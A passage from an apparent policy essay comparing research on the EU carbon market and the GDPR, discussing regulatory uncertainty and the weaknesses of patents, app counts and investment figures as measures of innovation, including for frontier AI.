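Uncertainty can discourage companies even when the rule is affordable. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps partly because of an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Carmakers, by contrast, knew which gases they had to reduce and by how much, although each postponement rewarded those who had waited. In the carbon market, permits for future delivery cost more than current ones, which suggests that companies expected the limits to tighten. Regulated companies' share of low-carbon patents did not become clearly higher than other companies' until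 2008, when the market's stricter second phase began.

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Calel and Dechezleprêtre counted patents in the field the carbon market was meant to encourage. Janßen and colleagues counted all new apps, most of which had nothing to do with protecting privacy. A fairer comparison would also count new privacy technologies after the GDPR, such as ways to show advertisements without tracking people. The GDPR might then look better for innovation, although these inventions wouldn't necessarily make up for the missing apps.

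### What patents, apps and investment leave out

Patents measure development more directly than launch dates do, but companies keep many inventions secret, and patents vary greatly in value. The carbon researchers used European Patent Office filings partly because companies usually apply there only for their more valuable inventions. Aghion and colleagues used citations to separate major patents from minor ones, but citations take years to accumulate, so they are of little use for studying a recent rule. Patents would be a particularly poor measure of progress in frontier AI, because developers keep many of their training methods secret.

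App counts give a copy of someone else's game the same weight as a new messaging service. They also mix developers' decisions with the store's, as the dispute over Google's clean-up shows, and they omit improvements to existing apps. Counts of AI model releases have similar faults.

Investment reflects what people expect to earn, often years before there is anything to sell. It can fall because investors expect fewer good inventions, or because they expect the same inventions to make less money. It can also move to another country without reducing research worldwide. Investment figures omit what large companies spend from their own income, which would matter for any AI developer that pays for computing power out of sales.
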